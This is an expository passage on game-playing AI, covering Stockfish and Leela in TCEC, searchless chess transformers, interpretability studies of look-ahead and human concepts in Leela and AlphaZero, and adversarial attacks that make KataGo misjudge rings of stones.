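NNUE made surprisingly little difference to Stockfish's margin over Leela, which rose only from seven points to nine between seasons 18 and 19. Leela was improving too, and a 100-game match is too short to measure the change precisely. The organisers also choose many openings that favour one side, to avoid too many draws. Each engine plays both sides of an opening, so they often win one game each.

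Leela's two best results in the table came in 2023. Versions with transformers also won other TCEC events around that time. Monroe and colleagues report that Leela beat Stockfish in the final of the 11th TCEC Cup, a knockout event with 32 engines, and finished ahead of it in two larger tournaments with about 40 entrants each. Stockfish did better at Chess.com, where it won bullet, blitz and rapid championships in the same period. According to the Stockfish project, Leela was the challenger in most of those finals.

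The 2025 superfinal was fairly one-sided. According to My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025), Stockfish won five of the first ten game pairs and Leela won none. Leela also lost a drawn position on time, probably because of a bug, but this lowered its score by only half a point. Stockfish scored 57.5%, coincidentally almost the same as AlphaZero's score against Stockfish 8 in 2018.

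In 2026, Reckless, an engine by Arseniy Surkov and two co-authors, took Leela's place in the TCEC final. Its first application to enter TCEC was in August 2024. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* gives the top scores in the qualifying division as 35 for Stockfish, 34 for Reckless and 31 for Leela, from 56 games each. Torch, playing in TCEC for the first time, shared fourth place with 27. Reckless has the same basic design as Stockfish, an alpha-beta search with an NNUE evaluation.

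It is less clear that Reckless is stronger than Leela. Reckless lost the final to Stockfish by 59–41, a slightly worse result than any of Leela's in the table. In the forum discussion *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, Blass (2026) pointed this out after another member noted that Leela had scored 50% against Stockfish in the qualifying division. Blass gave that score little weight because it came from so few games. Reckless may have qualified mainly by beating the weaker engines more often, including winning four game pairs against Obsidian.

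Any ranking also depends on hardware. Leela needs graphics processors, while Stockfish runs on ordinary processors, so testers cannot run them on identical machines. Maharaj and colleagues describe a common workaround, the "Leela Ratio", which compares the number of positions each engine examines per second. The ratio uses the speeds in the match between AlphaZero and Stockfish 8 as the standard for equal hardware. This makes later matches comparable with that one but does not show that the original match was fair.

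### Fast search with learned judgment

On the best hardware, Stockfish 18 can examine more than 500 million positions a second, about four times Deep Blue's average in 1997. Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues note in *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) that modern engines still follow the search principles that Deep Blue used. But Stockfish now evaluates positions with a network trained on the scores of a slower, much larger network. It has therefore won its championships with both fast search and learned judgment.

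Stockfish was already strong through deep search, but better judgment still gained it about 90 rating points, even though it lost half its speed. The advantage over its old evaluation later grew to about 250 points. These gains are difficult to reconcile with the idea that search and judgment are separate routes to top play, since an engine that already searched deeply should then have gained almost nothing from better judgment. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, calls the choice between searching and evaluating a "pseudo-debate", since an engine obviously needs both.

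Stockfish's developers have continued to improve both its search and its judgment. In their tests, versions 16 to 19 each gained at most 44 to 50 points over the previous main version, though games between related engines tend to exaggerate differences. They also offer a more practical comparison for ordinary users, saying that version 17 can analyse a game at least six times as fast as version 14 with roughly the same quality. Neither figure separates the improvements in search from those in judgment.

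Stockfish's lead over Leela suggests that, in chess on current hardware, evaluating many positions quickly is somewhat more useful during a game than evaluating far fewer slowly. Slow evaluations have an advantage in training, because Leela needs to score a position only once for Stockfish's network to train on it, and that training can improve the network's evaluations in every later game.

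## Neural networks that play chess without search

Stockfish and Leela both search in every tournament game, so their results cannot show how strong their judgment is by itself. AlphaGo Zero's raw network gave a partial answer for Go, with a rating close to a European champion's. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested the question more directly in chess (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024). They trained a transformer to reproduce Stockfish's scores, then had it play without a tree search.

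### Training on Stockfish's scores

The researchers, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, downloaded ten million games that people had played on the chess website Lichess. For every legal move in every position, Stockfish 16 searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning. Scoring all 15.3 billion moves this way would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

The largest network has 270 million weights. It takes a position and one legal move as input. For each of 128 equal intervals between 0% and 100%, it outputs the probability that Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after that move falls in that interval. The move's score is the average of the intervals, weighted by these probabilities. In a position with 30 legal moves, the program runs the network 30 times and plays the move with the highest score.

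Memorisation cannot explain how well the network plays. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 test puzzles, though only 1.3% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data. A puzzle counted as solved only if the network found every move of the solution.

The program had some help from outside the network. The network receives only the current position, so it cannot detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. The program checked for this separately. The network also tended to drift in winning positions, where many moves scored close to 100% and it had no record of its earlier plan. When its top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish rated best. The published ratings therefore reflect a little search, though only in positions that were already almost won.

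### What a blitz rating of 2895 means

On Lichess, the network reached a blitz rating of 2895 in 174 games against people. That is higher than Kasparov's rating of 2815 in 1997, but the two ratings are on different scales. Lichess calculates its ratings from games among its own users, and *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) points out that online ratings run well above tournament ratings for players of equal strength. Blitz games also last only a few minutes, so people have little time to calculate, which probably helps an opponent with good instant judgment.

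Ruoss and colleagues describe the network's play against people as grandmaster level. Miłosz and colleagues think this label goes beyond the evidence and prefer "master", since nobody has tested such networks at the slow time limits of serious tournaments. The only other reported result against a person is in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), where a Leela network without search beat a player rated above 2100 by 5–0. This adds little evidence of grandmaster strength, because a player rated just 200 points above an opponent would win five decisive games in a row about a quarter of the time.

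DeepMind's network had a rating of only 2299 against other programs on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations. People tend to resign lost positions, whereas programs play on and give the network more chances to lose its advantage. People and programs rarely play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may not be comparable. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs punish more severely than people do. Chess masters who studied its games found that it often sacrificed pieces for an attack, sometimes unsoundly, and that when it lost to a program, the cause was usually a single tactical blunder.

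The third explanation is the most relevant here, because search is good at checking tactics. But the gap of almost 600 rating points cannot measure how much strength the network loses by not searching, because ratings depend so much on the choice of opponents. *CHSM8* (2026), which presents a chess network that follows written instructions about style, rates the same DeepMind network at 2505 from games against Stockfish. It also rates DeepMind's medium-sized network about 80 points above the largest one, whereas the largest was 40 points ahead in DeepMind's own tournament. Ratings of searchless networks are therefore best compared within a single tournament.

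### Policy, state values and action values

Ruoss and colleagues also compared three things that a network could learn from Stockfish. They used smaller networks, with nine million weights, and set the policy version's rating to zero:

| What the network predicts | How the program picks a move | Elo, trained on the same games | Elo, trained on the same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's best move (policy) | Plays the most probable move | 0 | 0 |
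| The value of a position (state value) | Tries each legal move and picks the position that is worst for the opponent | 257 | 264 |
| The value of a move (action value) | Scores each legal move from the current position | 492 | 252 |

A game provides far more scored moves than positions, so the action-value network had about 30 times as many training examples as the state-value and policy networks. Its advantage over the state-value network disappeared when all three learned from 40 million examples, but the policy network remained about 250 points behind.

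Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the policy network had less to learn from. Each training example recorded the move Stockfish chose, but not how good that move was or how close the alternatives came. They think training on Stockfish's full set of preferences would close most of the gap, but they did not test this.

The three versions also differ in how much they look ahead. The state-value program uses the rules of chess to produce every position it could reach in one move, evaluates each and picks the best, which is minimax at a depth of one ply. The action-value program is harder to classify because it considers every legal move in turn but never produces the resulting positions. Miłosz and colleagues describe it as a one-ply lookup. Only the policy program chooses its move from a single evaluation. DeepMind's best-known "searchless" result, the 2895 rating, came from the action-value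 version.

### Leela and AlphaZero without their search

Leela and AlphaZero have both a policy and a value output, so researchers can test the same network with no search, with a one-ply search and with a full tree search. Ruoss and colleagues did this in their tournament. Monroe and colleagues later ran another tournament with newer Leela networks, and put the ratings on the same scale by fixing the rating of DeepMind's largest network at 2299.

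| Network | Policy alone | One evaluation per legal move | Tree search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (2020 version) | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela, network T82 | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| DeepMind's 270-million-weight transformer | – | 2,299 | – |
| Leela, older convolutional network | 2,096 | 2,168 | – |
| Leela, 191-million-weight transformer | 2,374 | 2,466 | – |

Leela's best policy output, which takes one evaluation for each move played, had a higher rating than DeepMind's network, which takes one for every legal move. Monroe and colleagues estimate that Leela needed 7.6 billion operations per move and DeepMind's network 427 billion, about 56 times as many. They attribute Leela's advantage to a design that suits the geometry of the chessboard.

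Judgment alone still falls far short of top play. Removing a search of only 400 simulations lowered T82's rating by 566 points when it relied on its policy and by 440 when it compared moves by value. This suggests that search and judgment are not separate routes to top play, since an engine with such good judgment would otherwise have lost almost nothing.

The middle column of these ratings separates two effects that were combined in the AlphaGo comparison, where turning on the search gave each program both its value estimates and the ability to look ahead. Using the value output for one ply accounts for 215 of the 693 points that AlphaZero gained from search, and for 126 of T82's 566. The rest came from looking further ahead, with the policy helping to choose which moves to examine.

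Search added less to T82, the better network, than to AlphaZero's when measured from the policy alone. This would be expected if search and judgment were substitutes, but it is the opposite of what happened with AlphaGo. Search added 478 points to AlphaZero and 440 to T82 when measured from one-ply value play, a difference about as large as the margin of error. On this fairer comparison, the benefits of search and judgment are close to additive, as they were when Stockfish adopted a neural network.

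One-ply play is also an inefficient way to use a network. In DeepMind's timing tests, T82 took about 4 milliseconds per move with its policy, 117 when it evaluated every legal move, and 116 with the full 400-simulation search. The search was about 440 points stronger than one-ply play in the same time, and it concentrated its evaluations on promising lines instead of spreading them evenly over every legal move. The one-ply program was slow partly because it evaluated the moves one at a time.

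### Newer attempts

Leela's policy learns to imitate a search, so Miłosz and colleagues tried to retrain a released Leela network specifically to play without one. The network played against itself, choosing each move from one evaluation, and the training rewarded moves that improved its winning chances.

The best of Miłosz and colleagues' many versions gained only 17 Elo points, with a margin of error of 8. It scored 52% in a 1,000-game match against the original. The researchers warn that even this gain is probably inflated, because they picked the highest result from a large set. Modest retraining evidently doesn't come close to replacing the search.

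The experiment also shows why puzzle scores can mislead. A version of the network trained only on puzzle solutions solved 96.8% of a large test set, compared with 93.9% for the original, but its playing strength was 258 points lower. Most positions in a game don't have a single winning move, and this version had apparently become worse at playing them.

The original network's accuracy also fell steeply as puzzles required longer calculation. It solved 99.9% of mate-in-one puzzles, 92.6% of mate-in-three puzzles and 58.0% of mate-in-five puzzles. An ordinary search can prove a forced checkmate in five moves, given enough time.

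Even a limited search can make a network play better. Hamara and colleagues trained a network on five million of DeepMind's positions and combined it with a search that followed only the three most promising moves at each step. Its rating rose with each extra ply. At five plies, it examined at most 364 positions per move and reached a rating above 2500 against versions of Stockfish with limited strength.

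*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) covers a much wider range of search with one network. The network's rating was 1,658 with the policy alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, which took an estimated five seconds or less on a single graphics card. Returns diminished as the search grew, and the last tenfold increase added only 137 points. A much smaller network that learned from the first gained 176 points from the same increase. The difference between these gains is well within the margin of error, though it is in the direction expected if search can substitute for learned judgment.

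### Search condensed into a network

All of these networks learned chess from the results of searches. DeepMind's network trained on 15.3 billion moves, each of which Stockfish had scored after a search. The 191-million-weight Leela network learned from games in which an earlier version had searched 600 positions before every move. Training taught both networks to predict what a search would find, as it had for AlphaGo Zero and for Jones's agents in Hex.

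Condensing Stockfish into a network lost a lot of playing strength. In DeepMind's tournament, the version of Stockfish that scored the training moves rated 2,711, about 410 points above the network that learned from it. That version spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move, which wasted time on bad ones. When Stockfish could divide roughly the same total time freely among moves, it rated 2,935.

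Scoring the training moves more carefully did not obviously help. Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish ten times as long to score each move for one of their small networks, and the network's puzzle accuracy went from 84.0% to 83.3%. At least at that size, the network was apparently limited by how much of Stockfish's judgment it could learn. Larger networks trained on more games did better, but Ruoss and colleagues could not say whether even larger networks and more games would close the gap with Stockfish.

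The network's learned skill also depends on familiar positions. Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest network on Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on each player's back row at the start. Its Lichess rating against other programs fell from 2054 in ordinary chess to 1539. The rules for moving pieces are almost the same, so a program that relied on calculation should have lost fewer points.

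### Evidence of look-ahead inside Leela

A network without a tree search might still calculate ahead within its layers, or it might rely entirely on features of the current position, such as a knight that attacks two pieces at once. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence of such calculation in the policy output of a Leela transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. A Lichess program using a slightly smaller Leela policy without search had reached ratings above 2600.

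In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where a black pawn has to capture it, and then a rook gives checkmate on h4. The first move makes sense only because of the third. If the network looks ahead, something in its calculations should represent the rook's move to h4 before White moves the knight.

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that have a single winning first move. They kept those in which Leela gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50% and a tiny network gave none of them more than 10%. This removed puzzles that simple rules of thumb might solve. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious, so that there was one clear line to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

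Jenner and colleagues used a method called activation patching to test which squares' activations, the numbers that describe each square in a given layer, affected the choice of move:

1. They made a small change to the puzzle, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the winning move. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's output but hardly affected the tiny network's.
2. They ran Leela on both positions and saved the activations.
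3. They ran Leela on the original position again, but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the changed position.
4. They measured how far the probability of the correct move fell.

If the replacement makes a large difference, that square's activations must have contained information the network needed. In the early layers, the important square was the one the researchers had changed, and in the last layers, it was the destination of the first move. More surprisingly, the destination of the third move, h4 in the example, became important in the middle layers.

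Jenner and colleagues measured the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a move of probability p. In layer 10, replacing the activations of the third move's destination lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they left out the changed square and the first move's destination and took the most important of the 61 other squares in each puzzle. Replacing that square's activations lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

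They next studied the attention heads. One head in layer 12 often passed information from the third move's destination square to the first move's. The head has 4,096 connections, one for each ordered pair of squares. Removing only the connection from the third move's destination to the first's lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the other 4,095 together.

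The researchers also identified 22 of the network's 360 heads that follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. They took the heads for the type of piece making the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of that move's destination square. In the example, this would stop the network from computing what a rook on h4 attacks. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested this way, whereas blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

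Finally, they trained a probe, a small separate model used to extract information from the activations. It predicted the destination of the third move correctly in 92% of new puzzles. A probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights was correct in 15%, so the first probe was not computing the answer by itself. A probe can show only that information is present, but the patching results show that the network's choice depends on activations in the same place.

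### Longer lines and overridden solutions

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to longer puzzles and found signs that the network represents the fifth and even the seventh move of a line, counting both players' moves. The probe's accuracy dropped for moves further ahead and was quite low for the seventh, which seems to be near the limit.

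Jenner and colleagues had tested only single lines, so their results did not show whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz examined 609 puzzles with a second plausible line. When he disrupted the squares that mattered for one line, the network often switched to the other. This is closer to search than following a single line, although two lines are still very few.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that look-ahead does not always determine the move. They applied the network's final output step to the activations after each layer, which shows what move the network would choose if the calculation stopped there. Using almost the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the correct move ranked first after a middle layer but not in the final output. The network solved 23,601 puzzles.

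The network showed signs of look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles too. Its later layers had shifted towards safer moves and away from sacrifices, which are usually bad but won in these puzzles. When the researchers adjusted the activations to counteract this shift, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

In 97% of these mistakes, the network's value output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the policy chose, so comparing the two values would have corrected the mistake. This helps explain why one-ply value play is stronger than the policy, even when both come from the same network.

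This evidence is limited because the three studies examined essentially the same network and mostly used difficult tactical puzzles with forced replies, where look-ahead is most likely to appear. In 83% of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. Cruz likewise found that the results varied greatly with the pattern of squares, and that in some groups no single attention head mattered much. Nobody has yet described the network's full procedure or measured how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions.

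### Search and judgment as a matter of degree

In some positions, a single evaluation by Leela's raw network includes a rough calculation of the next few plies as well as a judgment of the position. Comparing an engine with and without search therefore means comparing a lot of look-ahead with a little. Counts of positions examined also leave out the network's look-ahead, because each evaluation is counted as one position even when the network has calculated beyond it.

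A tree search applies the rules exactly, so when it reaches checkmate it has proved that the line wins. The network's internal version of this search is approximate, and later layers can override it. A tree search can also continue for as long as the clock allows, whereas Leela's network passes every position through the same 15 layers, however complicated the position is. On a faster computer, its policy would choose the same move sooner, and its play would improve only if a program around the network used the extra time to search.

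## How learned judgment differs from human judgment

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game, so nothing in its training pushed its network to evaluate positions the way people do. It might have learned to do roughly what a strong player does, only more accurately, or it might choose good moves for reasons no player would recognise. Matches between engines show only who wins, so to find out, researchers have examined the networks themselves and looked for positions they badly misjudge.

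### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for familiar chess concepts using probes, which Jenner and colleagues later used to find look-ahead in Leela. They defined a concept as any rule that turns a position into a number. One concept equals 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise, while others score mobility or king safety. The team took many concepts from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation and wrote 116 more for features such as forks, pins and pawn structure. They then ran the network on positions from 100,000 human games.

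Each of the network's 20 main layers produces 16,384 numbers, 256 for every square. For each concept and layer, the researchers fitted a formula

ĉ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

where the z's are the layer's numbers, and the w's and b are weights chosen to bring the estimate ĉ close to the concept's true value c. The fitting procedure favoured formulas in which most weights were zero. This kept the probe simple, since a complicated one might have worked out the concept by itself. The researchers tested each formula on 30,000 new positions and scored it by

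r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the concept's average value. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

They repeated this for copies of the network saved during a training run of a million steps. For many concepts, the scores stayed low until about 32,000 steps, 3% of the run, and then rose quickly. The group's longer preprint, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), reports that the score for Stockfish's overall evaluation passed 0.75 by 64,000 steps. The same probes did poorly on an untrained network, so training had made the information much easier to extract. A second training run produced very similar results.

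The probe's worst errors included 12 positions that it rated better for White than Stockfish's formula did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula still counts that queen because Stockfish's search plays out captures before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search has no such rule, so its network's evaluation has to account for the coming capture. The two engines divide the work between search and judgment differently here, but they may still value a queen similarly.

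### The order of learning

In the preprint, the researchers also tried to reproduce AlphaZero's value estimates from human concepts alone. When they used only the difference in piece counts, the best-fitting weights settled close to the textbook values after about 128,000 training steps. These were roughly the figures in Shannon's paper, although AlphaZero had not been given any piece values. Material began to matter at about 16,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility became important from about 32,000.

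Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, studied games between saved versions of AlphaZero before he saw these results. He thought the version at 16,000 training steps had a crude understanding of material and the one at 32,000 a solid one. Later versions improved mainly in king safety, by judging better which attacks would succeed. His account fits the statistical results well. Human beginners also learn the values of the pieces first.

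Human players and AlphaZero were less alike in how their openings developed. In the oldest recorded games, people nearly always began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and they took up other first moves over the following centuries. AlphaZero started by treating all 20 first moves as equally good and gradually narrowed its choice. It also quickly adopted the Berlin defence, a reply to a standard opening. Experts had long considered this defence slightly worse for Black, until Kramnik made it popular.

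But only two of four training runs preferred the Berlin, giving it a probability of about 90%. The other two preferred the traditional reply about as strongly. Copies of AlphaZero that differed only in their random starting weights could therefore disagree with each other as sharply as with older human opinion. McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between the two replies, so the disagreement is probably weak evidence of who understands chess better.

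### What the probes did not explain

The probe could barely detect some concepts, a disproportionate number of which concerned pawns. This may be partly because the probe uses a formula with few non-zero weights, which is poorly suited to concepts that depend on many pieces.

Stockfish's measures of threats and material could be predicted with a simple formula most accurately from the early layers of AlphaZero's trained network, and less accurately from the later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses this information and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a simple formula cannot capture. There is also some evidence that AlphaZero values unequal material differently from Stockfish.

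*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drop in a chess transformer with 270 million weights. Probes identified concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones. The paper describes this as a drift towards "alien representations", which may be too strong, since a network that no longer needed a familiar concept in its deeper layers would show the same drop.

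McGrath and colleagues also looked for patterns without starting from a list of concepts. They summarised each layer's activity as 36 recurring patterns, 720 in total. A few had clear meanings, such as one that tracked how many enemy pieces could move to each square, but most of those in the later layers remained unexplained. As with Leela, a successful probe does not show that the network uses the concept to choose its move.

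AlphaZero's judgment therefore overlaps a good deal with human judgment. It is harder to say how much of it differs, because probes for human concepts can detect only those concepts.

### Concepts missing from human games

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked specifically for knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack. They had first described the work in a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Their method had four stages:

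1. Choose positions. They picked positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Such positions probably depend on something AlphaZero learned late.
2. Extract candidates. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with inferior lines that it had also examined. They looked for a set of weights, most of them zero, that gave the network's numbers a higher total at each step of the chosen line than at the same step of the others. Each set of weights was a candidate concept.
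3. Test whether a program can learn it. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the final one on a candidate's positions, trained it on some examples and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. Test whether it is new. They kept a candidate only if patterns in the network's response to AlphaZero's games reproduced it better than patterns from human games did. This removed another 27.1% of those that remained.

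Fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

The second stage covered plans that achieve something and, by reversing the comparison, plans that prevent something. The researchers ignored pairs of lines that the search had rated about equally, since the choice between them might have been arbitrary.

The last filter relies on a difference between AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games. In one late layer, the network's responses to AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for grandmasters' games. The positions themselves varied in about the same number of directions, 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for grandmasters. This is a reasonable way to measure novelty without asking anyone's opinion, but it covers only what appears in a sample of games. A grandmaster might know an idea but seldom have a chance to play it.

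### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues then tested the concepts on four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, covering three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or how the puzzles were grouped. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

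| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. This seemingly pointless detour matters because Black's pawn move weakens the king's position. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a trade that would lose the game without this weakness. With it, White has the better game despite losing about three points in the trade by the usual count.

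Strong players know the ideas of provoking a weakness and sacrificing material, but combining them here for a long-term advantage was unusual. After studying this concept, the grandmaster solved two of four puzzles, up from none of four.

The results are encouraging but far from conclusive. The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did worse on two and showed no change on three. If the lessons had no effect and each change was equally likely to go either way, at least eight of the ten changes would be improvements about 5% of the time. Only one grandmaster studied each concept, and there was no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may simply have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves, though they think this is less likely with players who routinely search for such moves.

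AlphaZero may play chess differently from people for two reasons. People develop habits about which ideas suit which positions, while AlphaZero seems to put less weight on material and to switch more readily from one side of the board to the other. People also play to beat particular opponents, who may be tired or short of time, while AlphaZero was trained to find the best move. Some apparent differences in judgment may therefore come from different goals.

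### Human Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go provides much more evidence of people learning from machines. Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, lost 3–0 to AlphaGo Master in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying afterward that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They compared each move with a superhuman program's choice, generating 58 billion game patterns, or about 10,000 per move. Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also made more moves that had not appeared in earlier games, and these new moves became associated with better play.

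The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement, but two Go studies summarised in *Computers and chess masters*, a study of how AI has affected elite chess players, make it more likely. Choi and colleagues found that move quality stayed fairly stable until a free engine based on deep learning came out in early 2017. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years, with younger players gaining the most. Shin and colleagues found that players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did.

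All these measurements use a program to rate moves, so a player who memorises the openings it rates highest will score better without necessarily understanding them. Players have certainly done some copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017. The increase in new moves suggests that players also did more than copy, although a move that is new to human games can still have been copied from a program.

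If even part of the improvement reflects understanding, then people can use some of what the programs learned, even though they think far more slowly. Human thinking did not speed up in 2017, and even strong players consciously examine at most a few positions a second. Finding the new ideas took an enormous amount of computation, but a person can use them without repeating it. The grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study likewise learned from lines that AlphaZero's search had already worked out. In both games, people have absorbed only a small part of what the programs can do, and the rest may be too complicated or too dependent on search for them to use.

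### Circular groups that KataGo misjudges

Learned judgment can also be worse than human judgment. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat the open-source engine KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings strong enough for superhuman play, although it does not otherwise play Go well.

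The adversary draws KataGo into building a ring of connected stones around some of the adversary's own stones. It then surrounds the ring and slowly fills its remaining liberties. KataGo's network continues to rate the ring as safe until KataGo can no longer save it. The adversary then captures the whole ring, which is usually large enough to decide the game.

The weakness extends beyond KataGo. One of the paper's co-authors, a Go expert, learned the method and used it without a computer's help to win convincingly against a range of superhuman programs. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, note that people find it easy to play correctly around these rings. In these positions, a person has better judgment than programs that would beat any professional in a normal game.

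The cause of the networks' mistake is uncertain. A convolutional network might add up a chain's liberties stone by stone and, when the chain forms a ring, count the same ones twice. But Tseng and colleagues found that a transformer was vulnerable too, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

### Retraining as a defence

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training data. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo, which searched 4,096 positions per move. In February 2024, the developers added positions from this attack and another new one. A third adversary still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo now searched 65,536 positions per move. This adversary used a larger, more elongated ring than the original.

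Tseng and colleagues also tried alternating many rounds of attack and retraining. This and their other defences gave some protection against known attacks, but none held up against a newly trained adversary. The new adversaries won less often than the original attack did, so retraining probably made the weakness harder to exploit. The network seems to have learned more about particular kinds of ring than about rings in general. A person who understands why one ring is in danger can recognise the same danger in a ring of a different shape.

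KataGo's record shows that an engine can be very strong on average and still misjudge some positions. An engine's rating comes from games in which both sides try to play well, and those games may almost never contain such a ring. Self-play has the same limitation. If neither copy of the program aims for these positions, a mistake in evaluating them rarely affects the result, so training does little to correct it. The adversary was trained to look for such mistakes.

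The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because nobody has trained a program for thousands of games against an unchanging copy of a grandmaster. Such a program might find equally embarrassing mistakes. Kasparov did something similar in 1996, when he found and exploited weaknesses in the first Deep Blue. However, a human opponent can change plans after the first loss, while KataGo's network stays the same until somebody retrains it.

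### Why more search repairs so little

Extra search makes the original attack less reliable but does not stop it. Wang and colleagues report that their adversary could still beat KataGo even when KataGo searched up to 10 million positions per move. At AlphaZero's speed of 60,000 positions a second, that search would take nearly three minutes per move.

If a Go network wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe in every position that contains it, Monte Carlo tree search cannot average out the error, because nearly every position it examines contains that ring. Averaging failed in the same way in earlier Go programs whose playouts became too predictable.

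The search can correct the error only by following the play far enough to reach positions that the network evaluates correctly, such as those just before the capture. Suppose, for simplicity, that it considers two plausible moves at each turn. A search of 65,536 positions then reaches 16 plies ahead, and one of 10 million reaches about 23. If KataGo must act 30 plies before the capture to save the ring, it needs to examine about a billion positions. In practice, it could need more, because a network that evaluates the ring as safe is less likely to recommend the moves that would save it.

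Stockfish had a similar difficulty with Leela's fortress. In principle, enough search would correct either mistake, since both games have definite rules and results. But the amount of search needed depends on how long the consequences take to appear, and an opponent who knows about the weakness can choose positions that delay them.
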